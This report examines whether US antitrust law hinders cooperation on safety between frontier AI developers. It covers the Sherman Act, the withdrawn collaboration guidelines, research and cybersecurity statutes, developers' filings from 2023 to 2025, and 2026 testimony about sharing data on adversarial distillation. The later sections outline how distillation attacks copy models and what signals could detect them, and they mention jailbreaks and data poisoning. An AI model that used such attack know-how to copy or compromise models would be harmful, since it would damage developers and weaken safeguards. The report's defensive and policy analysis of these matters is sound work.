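# AI developers' public statements that antitrust law hinders cooperation on safety

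## What does competition law have to do with cooperation on AI safety?

Competition law, called antitrust law in the United States, restricts what rival companies may agree with one another. Since 2023, several frontier developers (companies that train AI models at or near the limit of current capability), including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, have said publicly that this law hinders them from cooperating on safety. So has their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum (FMF), a non-profit through which Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI share safety and security information. The cooperation they have in mind ranges from passing on a warning about an attack to slowing development together, and the legal risk varies greatly across that range.

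Most of the discussion concerns Section 1 of the US Sherman Act of 1890, which outlaws all contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade between the states or with foreign countries. Courts have read it as forbidding only unreasonable restraints, because every contract restrains the parties to it and a literal reading would outlaw almost any commercial contract. A violation can be a crime as well as a civil wrong, with a maximum penalty of a $100 million fine for a company, or a $1 million fine and ten years in prison for an individual.

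Suppose two rival labs, A and B, are each close to releasing a new model, and each finds that its model is unexpectedly good at breaking into computer systems.

### Separate delays

If Lab A postpones its release by two months to run more tests, and Lab B reads the news and postpones too, customers wait longer for both models. A cartel might aim for the same result, but Section 1 does not apply here because the labs have not agreed to anything. Felstead (2025) concludes in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, a legal survey that favors reform, that a lab is unlikely to fall under the statute if it pauses voluntarily, without any express or implied agreement.

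Federal prosecutors look for an agreement, understanding or meeting of minds between at least two competitors, according to the Department of Justice manual that Felstead quotes. It need not be a contract, and prosecutors do not have to prove that anyone carried it out, because the agreement is itself the offense. Felstead also cites the Supreme Court's decision in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) for the rule that tacit coordination between the few firms in a concentrated market does not violate Section 1. Under that rule, Lab B may hold back because it sees Lab A doing so, but the rule no longer covers them once they assure each other that both will wait.

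### An exchange of threat data

A week later, Lab A's security staff discover that criminals are using a sequence of prompts to get past its model's safeguards. They send Lab B the prompts and the account patterns that exposed the criminals, and Lab B sends back similar information. The labs now have an informal arrangement that a court could examine. The court would ordinarily apply the rule of reason, which weighs an agreement's harm to competition against its benefits to competition.

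From 2000 to 2024, the *Antitrust Guidelines for Collaborations Among Competitors* (2000) set out how the agencies that issued them, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Department of Justice, applied that test. The two agencies share civil antitrust enforcement. They compared competition under the agreement with how it would likely be without the agreement. They looked first at the agreement's nature and business purpose. If that raised a concern, they usually went on to examine the firms' market shares, how far the firms could still compete independently, and how likely new competitors were to enter the market. They considered the agreement's benefits only if they found a likely harm, and then they also asked whether the agreement was reasonably necessary to obtain those benefits. An agreement was not reasonably necessary if the firms could have achieved much the same through practical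 and significantly less restrictive means.

The antitrust risk of exchanging information depends mostly on what is exchanged. In the guidelines, the agencies were more concerned about data on prices, output, costs or strategic planning than about less sensitive information. They were also more concerned about current and future plans than about historical data, and about figures for a single company than about aggregates. Safeguards such as using an independent intermediary or keeping marketing staff out of a research project lowered the risk.

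Under these distinctions, labs can share malicious prompts and account patterns with little antitrust risk, but sharing a projected release date is riskier, even in the same email. Safety information can be hard to separate from commercially sensitive information in practice. Felstead points out that a lab testing a rival's unreleased model might learn such sensitive facts from it. He nonetheless thinks that joint testing and sharing incident reports are unlikely to raise serious antitrust concerns, and that courts would probably uphold most such efforts if challenged.

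### An agreed release date

Finally, the heads of the two labs agree by phone that neither will release its model before 1 March. The delay may be no longer than the one each had chosen alone, but it is legally different because each lab has given up its freedom to decide and can count on the other to wait. This is an output restriction, an agreement between competitors to make, develop or sell less than they otherwise would.

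Courts have held agreements to restrict output per se illegal, along with price fixing, bid rigging and market division. Courts reason that such agreements so regularly raise prices or reduce output, and so rarely do any good, that a full inquiry into each one would waste the court's time. Once a court places an agreement in this category, it conclusively presumes that the agreement is illegal. Labs A and B could not defend themselves by showing that they had good motives, that the delay did no harm or that they lacked market power.

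Under the guidelines, the agencies would apply the rule of reason to an otherwise per se illegal term if the firms had combined significant capital, technology or other assets in a joint activity that benefits consumers, and if the term was reasonably necessary to that activity. Two labs that pooled staff and computing power to build a shared testing facility might qualify, but labs that only coordinated their schedules would not, because the agencies did not regard coordinating output decisions as integration. Courts have also declined to apply the per se rule to unfamiliar types of arrangement, and to industries in which the product could not exist without some common restraint, such as sports leagues, whose members must agree on rules before they can play one another. Courts can also apply an intermediate "quick look" analysis to agreements whose harm is obvious to anyone with a basic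 grasp of economics.

Even the rule of reason gives a safety agreement limited protection, because the only benefits that count are benefits to competition, such as lower prices, better products or faster innovation. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a case the agencies relied on in the guidelines, an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous construction. The Supreme Court refused to consider a defense that assumed competition itself is unreasonable. The agencies also said that a central question about joint research is whether an agreement makes it easier for firms to reduce their research efforts, for instance by slowing the pace. An agreed delay therefore carries real legal risk under either test, though how much depends on its terms. But if a statute or regulation required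 both labs to wait, complying would not violate antitrust law.

### Who can sue

The Department of Justice and the FTC can each bring civil cases, but only the Department can prosecute crimes. In practice it prosecutes only what enforcers call hard-core cartels. State attorneys general can sue under federal law on behalf of their residents, or under their own states' antitrust statutes. Businesses and individuals seeking damages bring most antitrust suits, according to FTC guidance that Felstead quotes.

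Private plaintiffs have a strong incentive to sue, because a successful claim usually earns treble damages, which are three times the loss the plaintiff proves. If business customers of labs A and B showed that the agreed delay had cost them $10 million, the labs would owe them $30 million. Lawyers can also combine many small claims into a class action, a single suit on behalf of everyone in the same position.

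No single official can rule out an antitrust case against a company, because many different parties can bring one. A federal antitrust chief may consider a safety arrangement harmless, and may even say so in writing, but that doesn't bind a state attorney general, a customer in California or the next administration.

### Guidelines, a research statute and letters on request

The 2000 guidelines gave companies some reassurance. They were not binding, but they showed how the agencies would reason and described two "safety zones" in which the agencies presumed a collaboration lawful. One zone covered firms with a combined market share of 20 percent or less. The other covered research ventures when at least three other independent research efforts could serve as close substitutes. Felstead doubts that either zone would have helped frontier developers much. A safety agreement is most useful when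 all the leading labs join it, but that would leave few independent rivals outside.

The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024. In *Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission Withdraw Guidelines for Collaboration Among Competitors* (2024), the Department of Justice and FTC explained that the case law had changed, that the guidelines relied on policy statements no longer in effect, and that they risked creating safe harbors with no basis in the antitrust statutes. The agencies also objected that the guidelines didn't address newer technologies, including artificial intelligence. They offered no replacement and referred businesses to the statutes and the case law. The FTC commissioners voted 3–2 for the withdrawal, and Andrew Ferguson, now the FTC's chairman, was one of the dissenters. In 2023, the agencies had already withdrawn older safe harbors for information sharing between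 competitors, according to the law firm ArentFox Schiff. In February 2026, the agencies asked for public comment on new guidance, according to the American Antitrust Institute's *AAI Comments on Revised Competitor Collaboration Guidelines* (2026).

The withdrawal did not change any statute or overrule any case, so an exchange of threat data that was lawful in November 2024 was still lawful in January 2025. But a company lawyer asked to approve the exchange could no longer point to the guidelines. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, an August 2026 article whose authors had advised the sponsors of a bill on the subject, argues that losing even these generic guidelines deepened the uncertainty. That seems right for routine technical contact, but the guidelines had never given companies much assurance that they could agree on a release date.

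Congress has provided firmer protection for joint research. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act, passed in 1984 and given its present name in 1993, requires courts to judge qualifying joint ventures under the rule of reason rather than treat them as per se illegal. Ventures that notify the Department of Justice and the FTC can limit a plaintiff to actual rather than treble damages. A defendant that wins may recover its legal fees. Standards bodies receive the same protection when they develop standards. The Act's definition of a joint venture includes experiments, the testing of models and prototypes, and the exchange of research information. On Felstead's reading, two labs that jointly designed a test for dangerous capabilities would probably qualify.

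The Act's rule-of-reason protection applies to making or performing "a contract to carry out a joint venture", but much useful cooperation between frontier developers consists of one engineer calling another. The *Just Security* article describes the notification route as generally unavailable for that reason. The Act also excludes agreements that restrict the marketing, distribution or provision of a participant's products, and agreements that divide markets. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, reads these exclusions as ruling out coordinated pauses unless Congress amends the Act. Labs A and B could probably get the Act's protection for a joint testing program, but not for their promise about 1 March.

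A company can also ask about a specific plan before carrying it out. The Department of Justice responds with a business review letter stating whether it intends to challenge the plan, and the FTC has a comparable procedure for advisory opinions. These procedures suit a standing program with fixed terms but work poorly in an emergency, because an answer often takes months, according to Just Security. The letter also states only the agency's own intentions, although courts may find agency guidance persuasive in private and state cases, according to a 2026 law-firm analysis on Mondaq.

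### The cybersecurity precedent

American companies raised a similar worry about cybersecurity in the early 2010s. Some hesitated to tell competitors about attacks on their networks because their lawyers had advised them that sharing information might raise antitrust concerns. On 10 April 2014 the Department of Justice and the FTC responded with a joint policy statement, saying they did not believe antitrust "is – or should be – a roadblock to legitimate cybersecurity information sharing". They reasoned that the technical signature of an attack reveals little to a competitor about prices, output or business plans. When the agencies withdrew the general guidelines ten years later, they expressly left this statement in force.

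As Venable's *FTC and DOJ Issue Antitrust Policy Statement on Sharing Cybersecurity Information* (2014) pointed out, the statement gave companies neither protection from liability nor a safe harbor, though industry had wanted both. This is a common weakness of agency guidance. Congress provided both protections 20 months later in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. Its antitrust exemption allows private companies to exchange cyber threat indicators or defensive measures, or to help one another prevent, investigate or mitigate a cybersecurity threat, provided that they do so for cybersecurity purposes. The *Just Security* article says that these protections may not have greatly changed what companies could lawfully do, but that they gave companies certainty. The episode therefore supports the claims that the sharing was probably lawful all along and that companies still held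 back until someone with authority settled the question.

That certainty has since weakened. Congress passed the 2015 Act for ten years, and it expired on 30 September 2025. Congress revived it in November 2025 and, after a second lapse of several days following 30 January 2026, renewed it to the end of September 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026*, 2026). Alger's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Temporarily Extended* (2026) reported that the House of Representatives had approved another extension, to 11 December 2026.

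Specialists disagree about how far the Act already covers AI. Felstead sees some merit in the argument that its existing language covers relevant research shared between frontier labs, though he would prefer an express provision. The *Just Security* article, which calls for a new statute, argues that an act written for traditional cybersecurity does not cover the present risks. For labs A and B, the answer may depend on what the criminals wanted. Prompts that helped them break into computer networks look much like cyber threat indicators, but prompts that elicited instructions for making a pathogen fit the definition less easily. The agreement to wait until 1 March is neither a threat indicator nor a defensive measure in any ordinary sense. The Mondaq analysis likewise cautions that the 2014 statement does not necessarily resolve questions about release timing or the pace of development.

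## What did AI developers tell the US government about antitrust from 2023 to 2025?

Anthropic made the clearest early request in June 2023, when it asked regulators to explain which kinds of safety coordination antitrust law permits. Its filing dealt mostly with testing and auditing. OpenAI answered the same government inquiry that month without mentioning antitrust. In developers' 2025 proposals to the White House for a national AI plan, the requests that drew attention concerned copyright, export controls and state laws.

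In April 2023, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the Department of Commerce, asked for comments on AI accountability, meaning the tests, audits and other checks that could show whether an AI system deserves trust. It received roughly 1,447 written responses (NTIA 2023). NTIA advises on policy and does not enforce antitrust law, so a request to NTIA could reach the antitrust enforcers, the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission, only indirectly.

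### Anthropic's request

Anthropic's 21-page *AI Accountability Policy Comment* (2023) opens with seven recommendations, the last of which concerns antitrust: "Regulators should issue guidance on permissible AI industry safety coordination given current antitrust laws." Anthropic said this guidance would reduce legal uncertainty and advance shared goals by showing companies how to work together in the public interest without breaking the law. It repeated the request in a public summary, *Charting a path to AI accountability*, which the Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, dates to 13 June 2023.

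Anthropic raised antitrust in reply to a question about whether intellectual property, nondisclosure agreements and other legal entitlements help or hinder accountability. It named two current impediments: unclear ownership of AI-generated content, and copyright and privacy laws that had not kept pace with the technology. It then proposed three improvements: clarity on antitrust, nondisclosure agreements for auditors, and protection for whistleblowers. Anthropic wrote that clarity on antitrust would help determine "whether and how AI labs can coordinate on safety standards". It said that sensible coordination on "consumer-friendly standards seems possible", but that it would welcome guidance. The company evidently expected the law to allow at least some coordination already.

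NTIA also asked what obstructs the flow of information needed for accountability, and what the most significant barriers in the private sector were. Anthropic answered that outside examiners might leak model weights (the numerical values that make up a trained model), that evaluations are hard to design, that companies had done little to standardize red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), and that external audits take a lot of staff time. It did not mention antitrust in either answer. This is only weak evidence about cooperation between rivals, because the questions were mainly about access for outside auditors, but a company whose lawyers were blocking important safety work could have reported it there.

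In its comment, Anthropic described the legal risk only as "violating antitrust laws". It did not name a statute, an enforcement agency or a penalty, or describe any project it had dropped or delayed. Its proposed remedy, guidance under current law, was modest because it would not have changed anyone's liability. Anthropic did not refer to the agencies' general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which were still in force at the time, so it is unclear whether it had found them inadequate.

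Safety standards are also among the less risky subjects for competitors to discuss, and Congress had already given standards bodies some antitrust protection. Two labs that agree on how to measure how well a model can assist a cyberattack can still set their own release dates. The antitrust risk rises if they also agree not to release any model that scores above a certain level. Anthropic did not say whether the standards it had in mind would cover only measurement or also restrict releases.

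Anthropic wanted government rules, rather than agreements between labs, to govern the most important decisions. It asked for mandatory external red teaming before release and a risk threshold that would eventually apply to all models. If a model exceeded the threshold and its safeguards were insufficient, the developer would halt deployment and notify regulators. Anthropic also wanted developers to register large training runs confidentially with their home government before starting them. Antitrust law would pose little difficulty for such rules, so guidance on voluntary coordination would have mattered most before they took effect, or if they never did.

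Anthropic's comment also warned that disclosures and audits could expose trade secrets and accelerate the race between developers. It added that developers would worry more about an audit if competitors saw the results. A lab with that commercial worry might withhold information from a rival even if the Department of Justice had approved the exchange in writing.

Anthropic made the request in June 2023, but Felstead dates it to 2024 in his legal survey and describes it as recent. In his March 2026 article, he again attributes the request to a recent statement, and he quotes Anthropic as asking whether labs can "collaborate" on safety standards, where the original has "coordinate". The date error matters more than the misquotation because Anthropic was asking for guidance to be added to an existing framework, which the agencies withdrew 18 months later. A reader who takes the statement as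 new may think that Anthropic was responding to the withdrawal.

### OpenAI's comment and Altman's answers to senators

In its *Comment on NTIA AI Accountability Policy* (2023), submitted on 12 June, OpenAI described its own testing and supported registration and licensing for future generations of the most capable models. It said licensed developers might have to assess risks before deployment and adopt state-of-the-art safeguards. OpenAI mentioned competition only once, when it asked that any new regulation preserve everyone's ability to "fairly compete and innovate". It did not ask for antitrust guidance, an exemption or a safe harbor.

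In the comment's section on open challenges, OpenAI discussed how to assess dangerous capabilities, choose outside assessors and design a licensing system. It said that it was already working with academic and industry experts on assessing dangerous capabilities and hoped to contribute to shared best practices. It did not tell NTIA that the law limited that work, though it may have had legal concerns that it kept private.

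Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee a month earlier, on 16 May. According to an account carried by the AI Now Institute, a policy research center, members of the subcommittee suggested antitrust rules to stop companies like Microsoft and Google from monopolizing the new market. They worried that a few companies would gain too much power, a concern that would have conflicted with a request for more freedom to coordinate with those companies.

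Senators then sent written questions, some broad enough that an answer could raise any legal concern. Senator Kennedy asked which factors were most important for Congress to consider when writing AI legislation. In *Questions for the Record*, Altman (2023) replied on 22 June that existing laws already applied to AI, that governments should harmonize their expectations, and that companies could make voluntary commitments on matters such as testing before release. He again supported registration, disclosure and licensing for the most capable future models. Senator Durbin asked which guardrails or regulations Altman supported and what a liability framework should contain. Altman discussed how to divide responsibility between AI services, the businesses that build on them and their users. He did not raise antitrust in his answers to Kennedy, Durbin or Senator Tillis.

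In one of these answers, about tests for dangerous capabilities, Altman said that standardized evaluations were an active focus of research at OpenAI and at other frontier labs such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. He did not suggest that the companies needed legal permission to coordinate this work, although Anthropic wanted antitrust guidance for coordination on much the same subject.

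OpenAI had also made a public promise that would raise a harder antitrust question than common tests. Its charter commits it to "stop competing with and start assisting" another project that comes close to building artificial general intelligence first, if that project shares its values and is safety-conscious. OpenAI says it will settle the details in "case-by-case agreements". Felstead points out that OpenAI could probably stop competing on its own without breaching Section 1, but that assisting another lab would presumably require that lab's consent. A court might then treat the arrangement as an output restriction. He also notes that OpenAI has never defined which projects would qualify or how it would tell that one was close, so the promise may never take effect. OpenAI did not ask NTIA how antitrust law would treat the promise.

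### Google's papers and the claim about three companies

The *Just Security* article of August 2026 describes a broader early record, stating that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have for years called for government action, suggesting that antitrust concerns are a barrier to collaboration on security risks. *Just Security* does not quote or date the companies' statements in the text. Anthropic's comment supports the part about government action, but "barrier" is stronger than anything in that comment. OpenAI's comment to NTIA supports neither part, so the claim about OpenAI must depend on some other statement.

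Google's 2023 white paper for governments, *A Policy Agenda for Responsible Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, described a need to prevent malicious uses of AI and "to work collectively to address bad actors". Companies later sought legal protection for this kind of cooperation, but the phrase does not identify a legal risk. In an accompanying post, *A policy agenda for responsible AI progress*, Google rejected calls to halt technological advances. It argued that a halt was unlikely to succeed and would risk losing AI's benefits and falling behind those who continued. These practical objections would apply even if competitors were legally free to agree on a halt.

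Google also responded to NTIA. According to Search Engine Journal, Google recommended a "hub-and-spoke" model, in which regulators for each sector would oversee AI with guidance from a central agency, and supported clarifying how existing laws apply to AI. That could include antitrust law, but it is much less specific than Anthropic's request.

*Lab Statements on AI Governance*, a survey from the same period by Wei, Moulange and colleagues, screened public statements by OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic for support of various policy proposals. It recorded support from all three for coordination between labs on safety, with or without governments, in areas such as capability limits, research and evaluation. Only Anthropic's entry mentions a wish for clarity on antitrust law. For Google, the survey cited voluntary commitments made at the White House in July 2023, and Wei and colleagues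 thought that Google's NTIA comment might also refer to coordination between labs. For OpenAI, it cited the same commitments and a statement about coordinating the use of computing power.

The survey took nine person-hours, and Wei and colleagues caution that a longer search might have found more, so Google or OpenAI may have raised the subject in statements the survey missed. Still, neither the survey's entry for OpenAI nor OpenAI's NTIA comment shows the company asking how competitors could lawfully agree to limit the computing power they use for training. Such an agreement would probably attract more antitrust scrutiny than a common safety test, because it would restrain the competitors' research directly.

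Within weeks of Anthropic's request for guidance, Meta, Amazon, Microsoft and Inflection AI joined the three labs in making the White House commitments, and OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic then set up the FMF. Legal uncertainty evidently did not prevent the companies from making broad public commitments or setting up a common forum, though it may have affected what members were willing to discuss inside it.

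### The AI Action Plan and the 2025 hearing

In February 2025, soon after the agencies withdrew the collaboration guidelines, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy asked for ideas for the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, which gave the developers another opportunity to raise antitrust. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were among those who responded before the 15 March deadline, according to Just Security's overview of the submissions.

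OpenAI sent its proposals on 13 March 2025, opening with President Trump's statement that the United States should sustain and enhance its global dominance in AI (Lehane, 2025). According to FGS Global (2025), a consultancy, OpenAI and Google both asked for federal law to override state AI laws and for balanced export controls, and OpenAI also wanted AI systems to be allowed to learn from copyrighted material. Anthropic asked the government to preserve the AI Safety Institute, have its standards institute develop national security evaluations, and restrict exports of Nvidia's H20 chips to China.

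Some of Google's proposals were also similar to Anthropic's 2023 request. Google called for widely adopted technical standards and security protocols for frontier models, building on the Commerce Department's role in international standardization. It also wanted the government to work with industry and allied countries on protocols for identifying national security risks. If the government led this work, companies would have less need to negotiate directly with one another, although they might still need antitrust advice about what to exchange. Google did not raise that issue in these proposals.

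Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan* described companies' long lists of risks they did not want to be liable for, laws they did not want to be subject to, and copyright rules they wanted to be exempt from. The coverage indicates that antitrust was not a leading theme, but the filings may still have included a brief request. Anthropic's 2023 request took up only a few sentences, and a journalist summarizing that comment could easily have left it out.

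On 8 May 2025, Altman testified to Congress for the first time in two years, at a Senate Commerce Committee hearing on how the United States could win the AI race. Fortune (2025) reported that the audience was largely friendly and that Altman warned against letting ill-considered regulation slow American AI down. In 2023 he had told senators that developers of the most capable models might need licenses. By 2025 he put more emphasis on speed, and a request for permission to slow down jointly with competitors would have fitted poorly with that message.

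At the same hearing, Senator Lisa Blunt Rochester asked Altman about OpenAI's reorganization, its commitment to using AI responsibly, and whether it would honor the statements in its charter, according to her office's *Senator Blunt Rochester Questions OpenAI CEO Sam Altman During Commerce Hearing* (2025). Those statements include the promise to stop competing with a rival and assist it, which poses a real antitrust problem, though her office described the question as one about OpenAI's conduct.

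### Who said that antitrust was preventing cooperation?

Anthropic's request shows that at least one developer was uncertain about the law. Uncertainty can stop a company from cooperating, but the company can also take legal advice and go ahead. To show that antitrust law had prevented cooperation, a developer would need to describe what it wanted to do with other companies and explain that it held back for legal reasons. Anthropic did not do this in 2023, nor did OpenAI in its comment or Altman in his answers to Kennedy, Tillis and Durbin.

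Outside specialists made the stronger claim. In 2024 the Institute for Law & AI argued that, without guidance or a safe harbor, cautious company lawyers were unlikely to allow "any significant cooperation or communication between rank and file employees". Just Security quotes this analysis and adds that employees of some leading developers often say in off-the-record meetings that their lawyers' antitrust concerns are a central reason for the lack of collaboration. If accurate, these accounts are better evidence than Anthropic's filing that antitrust law hinders cooperation in practice, because they describe decisions inside the companies. But the employees are anonymous, and readers cannot tell which projects they meant. The article's writers also helped to develop the legislation that the accounts support.

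Felstead argues that the possibility of an antitrust case may deter collaboration even if the fear is unfounded. This is plausible for a company facing treble damages, especially if it would pay the legal costs itself while the public received much of the benefit. The claim is hard to test from outside because a project that lawyers stop early may leave no public record.

Some cooperation went ahead in 2025. In March the FMF announced an information-sharing agreement between its members, though Felstead notes that very few details of how it works are public. OpenAI and Anthropic also carried out a joint safety evaluation that year, using models they had already released. Felstead suggests that they may have left out unreleased models for fear of regulatory scrutiny, but a wish to keep unreleased products secret from a competitor would explain the choice equally well. It was not until 2026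 that the FMF's executive director told Congress of a specific conversation that its members had avoided because of antitrust concerns.

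## What did the industry say antitrust stopped it from sharing in 2026?

In June 2026 Chris Meserole, the FMF's executive director, told a House subcommittee that antitrust law had made the forum's members cautious about even discussing how to identify adversarial distillation. They had not discussed how to counter it. Adversarial distillation means training a model on the outputs of another company's model, without permission, to copy its capabilities. Meserole was talking about exchanging information and acting against outsiders, and he did not say members wanted to slow down together. By then the same six companies had been exchanging other safety information for more than a year.

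### How adversarial distillation works

In distillation, a developer sends prompts to a strong "teacher" model, records the answers, and trains a weaker "student" model to give similar ones. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) says that frontier labs routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions for customers. The method requires only the teacher's answers, so anyone who can buy access to a model can try to copy some of what it does.

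Copying a model on a large scale takes many of its answers. Anthropic accused three Chinese labs, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of generating over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, in violation of its terms of service and regional restrictions. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could reach legitimately. If the traffic was spread fairly evenly, the volume on any one account would have revealed little, and Anthropic would have had to look for what the accounts had in common.

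The safety argument against the practice is that training on a teacher model's outputs transfers its capabilities without its security protections, as Meserole (2026) explained in *Written Testimony of Chris Meserole*. A foreign government could then use those capabilities against American infrastructure. If the copier releases the student model openly, criminals can use it too. A company that runs a closed model on its own servers can monitor users and block misuse, as Just Security points out, but it can't do this for a model that people download and run themselves.

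The companies also have a commercial reason to object, since a copier gets cheaply what they paid a great deal to develop. Under antitrust law, rivals who exchange data to keep weapons-related capabilities away from criminals have a better case than rivals who exchange it to hold off a low-priced competitor, but the same exchange could serve both purposes.

It is uncertain how much distillation has helped Chinese developers. Meserole told the subcommittee that foreign models used to take 12 to 18 months to match American capabilities and now took roughly 4 to 6. He added that an ecosystem for distilling American models had developed over the same period, and that he did not think the two facts were unrelated. Just Security reports that he testified that distillation attacks helped narrow the American lead, which is firmer than what he said. The article also cites the UK's AI Security Institute,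 which found that open-weight models trailed closed ones on cyber capabilities by 4 to 7 months in mid-2026, down from 6 to 10 months in 2025. Those figures support the trend Meserole described but do not establish its cause.

### Why detection may need several companies' data

Suppose a copier opens accounts with three American developers, connects to all of them through the same network of rented internet addresses, and sends each the same long list of programming problems. Each developer sees some moderately busy accounts. If the three compared records, they would find the same addresses and problems at all three companies in the same weeks.

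The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, has listed four kinds of data that companies could usefully exchange for this purpose, according to Just Security: account indicators, such as an email address or payment card that turns up repeatedly; network origins, which are the addresses that requests come from; behavioral patterns, such as the timing of requests and the way a script works through a list of topics; and hashed prompts. A hash is a short string of characters computed from a text. The same text always produces the same hash, so two companies can check whether they received an identical prompt without showing each other the wording. A copier can defeat the simplest version of this check by changing a word in each prompt.

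Sharing account records carries more antitrust risk than sharing network addresses, which resemble the attack signatures covered by the agencies' 2014 statement. Account records can show a competitor who a company's customers are and how heavily they use its product. Companies could lower that risk by exchanging only records of accounts they already suspect, or by having an intermediary report only the matches.

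Distillation also differs from the cyberattacks that the Department of Justice and the FTC had in mind in 2014. The suspected attacker is a competing developer and may also be a paying customer. If several American labs agreed to refuse it service, they would be agreeing on whom to supply, and American courts have condemned some joint refusals to deal. The labs would have good arguments in their defense, particularly if the customer had used false identities, but a company lawyer could still reasonably worry more about an agreed refusal than about sharing a list of addresses.

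### The disclosures of February 2026

Three developers made their accusations public within two weeks. In a footnote, Meserole lists a report by Google's threat intelligence group and a letter from OpenAI to the House Select Committee on China, both dated 12 February, and Anthropic's post of 23 February.

OpenAI presented distillation as a problem for the whole American industry. According to the Taipei Times (2026), it told the committee that DeepSeek was still trying to "free-ride" on what OpenAI and its American competitors had built, and that OpenAI had detected new methods designed to evade its defenses. Observers disagreed about what to call the conduct. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, described it as an allegation of theft in *OpenAI Alleges China's DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026). In Fortune, Lichtenberg (2026) placed Anthropic's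 accusations in a years-long debate over where fraud ends and standard industry practice begins.

Anthropic wrote on X that addressing the attacks would require "rapid, coordinated action among industry players, policymakers, and the broader AI community" (reproduced in The Tech Outlook's *DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax accused of extracting Claude’s capabilities*, 2026). It did not mention antitrust or any other legal obstacle, though the post was only three sentences long.

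Google's report was part of a quarterly series. Sandra Joyce, who heads Google's threat intelligence group, said at the June hearing that the group publishes findings it thinks will help defenders. Publishing lets Google warn its rivals without making an agreement with them, so it carries much less antitrust risk than a private arrangement. But the copiers can read the reports too, so a company that has found a reliable way to spot fraudulent accounts would rather tell other developers through a private channel.

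### The FMF's information-sharing agreement

The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) already had such a channel. On 28 March 2025, it said in *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* that all its member firms had signed a voluntary agreement, after a year of work with their experts and lawyers to define its scope and establish legal protections. Before then, the FMF had helped alert researchers at other member companies when Anthropic published several jailbreaks (prompts that get past a model's safeguards) and when OpenAI published threat reports.

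The agreement covers three categories of information:

- vulnerabilities in models, such as jailbreaks and data poisoning, in which someone plants harmful material in training data
- threats of unauthorized access to models or manipulation of them, including likely attackers, their methods and technical signs of an attack
- capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to develop chemical or biological weapons, carrying out cyberattacks or acting autonomously

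The agreement also limits what a company may do with the information it receives. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a brief dated 12 May, lists nine permitted uses, all confined to safety and security, including improving safeguards, testing models and detecting unauthorized access. For example, a member may use a rival's list of jailbreaks to make its own model refuse them, but not to plan a competing product. Such limits make an exchange easier to defend under the rule of reason.

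*FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, a Frontier Model Forum (FMF) update of 16 February 2026, reports that members had used the channel to exchange security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The FMF said it had also drawn on the agreement to develop evaluation datasets and guidance on prompts that have both harmless and dangerous uses in biology and cybersecurity. The May brief adds that the exchanges led to concrete safety and security improvements at member firms. The FMF does not say how many exchanges took place, which companies contributed or what changed as a result, so outsiders cannot judge how much the channel achieves.

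The FMF doesn't mention distillation in its examples for the three categories. Distillation might count as a threat, since copiers who open accounts under false names gain unauthorized access. But the examples mostly concern people who attack or misuse a model, and a copier can send harmless prompts. Members could reasonably have doubted whether the agreement their lawyers had approved covered this new subject.

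The channel is also limited to FMF members. Yusuf Mahmood told a House committee in April 2026 that xAI, like Google and Anthropic, had accused Chinese companies of distillation attacks. But the company, now called SpaceXAI, does not belong to the FMF, and neither do any startups, according to Just Security. If a copier moved from Claude to xAI's Grok, the members would therefore no longer be able to track it together. The FMF said in February that it planned to try sharing information with other frontier companies.

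On 6 April, Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported that the three rivals had also begun sharing information through the FMF to detect distillation attempts that violated their terms of service. It cited people familiar with the matter and called the collaboration rare. On 23 April the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, issued a memorandum on distillation. A critical article from Fudan University in Shanghai attributes the campaign against distillation to American unease about China's progress in AI, especially its open-source models. The companies would dispute that motive, but a lawyer for a Chinese developer could make the same argument in an American court.

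### What Meserole told Congress

The House Homeland Security Committee's subcommittee on cybersecurity and infrastructure protection held the hearing on 4 June 2026. The hearing covered how AI affects the security of critical infrastructure. Its notice, House Committee on Homeland Security Democrats' *The AI Security Landscape* (2026), lists four witnesses, including Meserole and Joyce.

Meserole wrote very little about antitrust in his ten-page statement. He wrote that information sharing within the industry "depends on clear guidance" about what security information companies may share under existing antitrust and export control law. He added in a footnote that guidance on adversarial distillation would be especially valuable. He did not write that the members had avoided any conversation. He described the existing channel positively and advised policymakers to strengthen such channels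 rather than create new ones.

He named export control law as well as antitrust, so a company might have withheld technical information out of concern about either. He also said he would not advocate specific policy measures, noting that the FMF has a policy against lobbying. His silence about an antitrust exemption is therefore weak evidence that members thought guidance would be enough.

Meserole went further when he answered questions. Representative Vince Fong asked what leverage China would gain if its models became embedded in the world's software, and what the United States should do about it. Meserole turned to distillation and said the information needed to counter it was spread across many companies. Speaking only for the FMF, he said antitrust law had led it to take "a fairly conservative approach" even to discussing how members might recognize distillation. "We have not had a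 conversation about how to counter it", he said, and gave existing antitrust concerns as the reason. These quotations come from a lightly edited transcript in Hendrix (2026), *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*, and Hendrix advised readers to check the video before quoting it.

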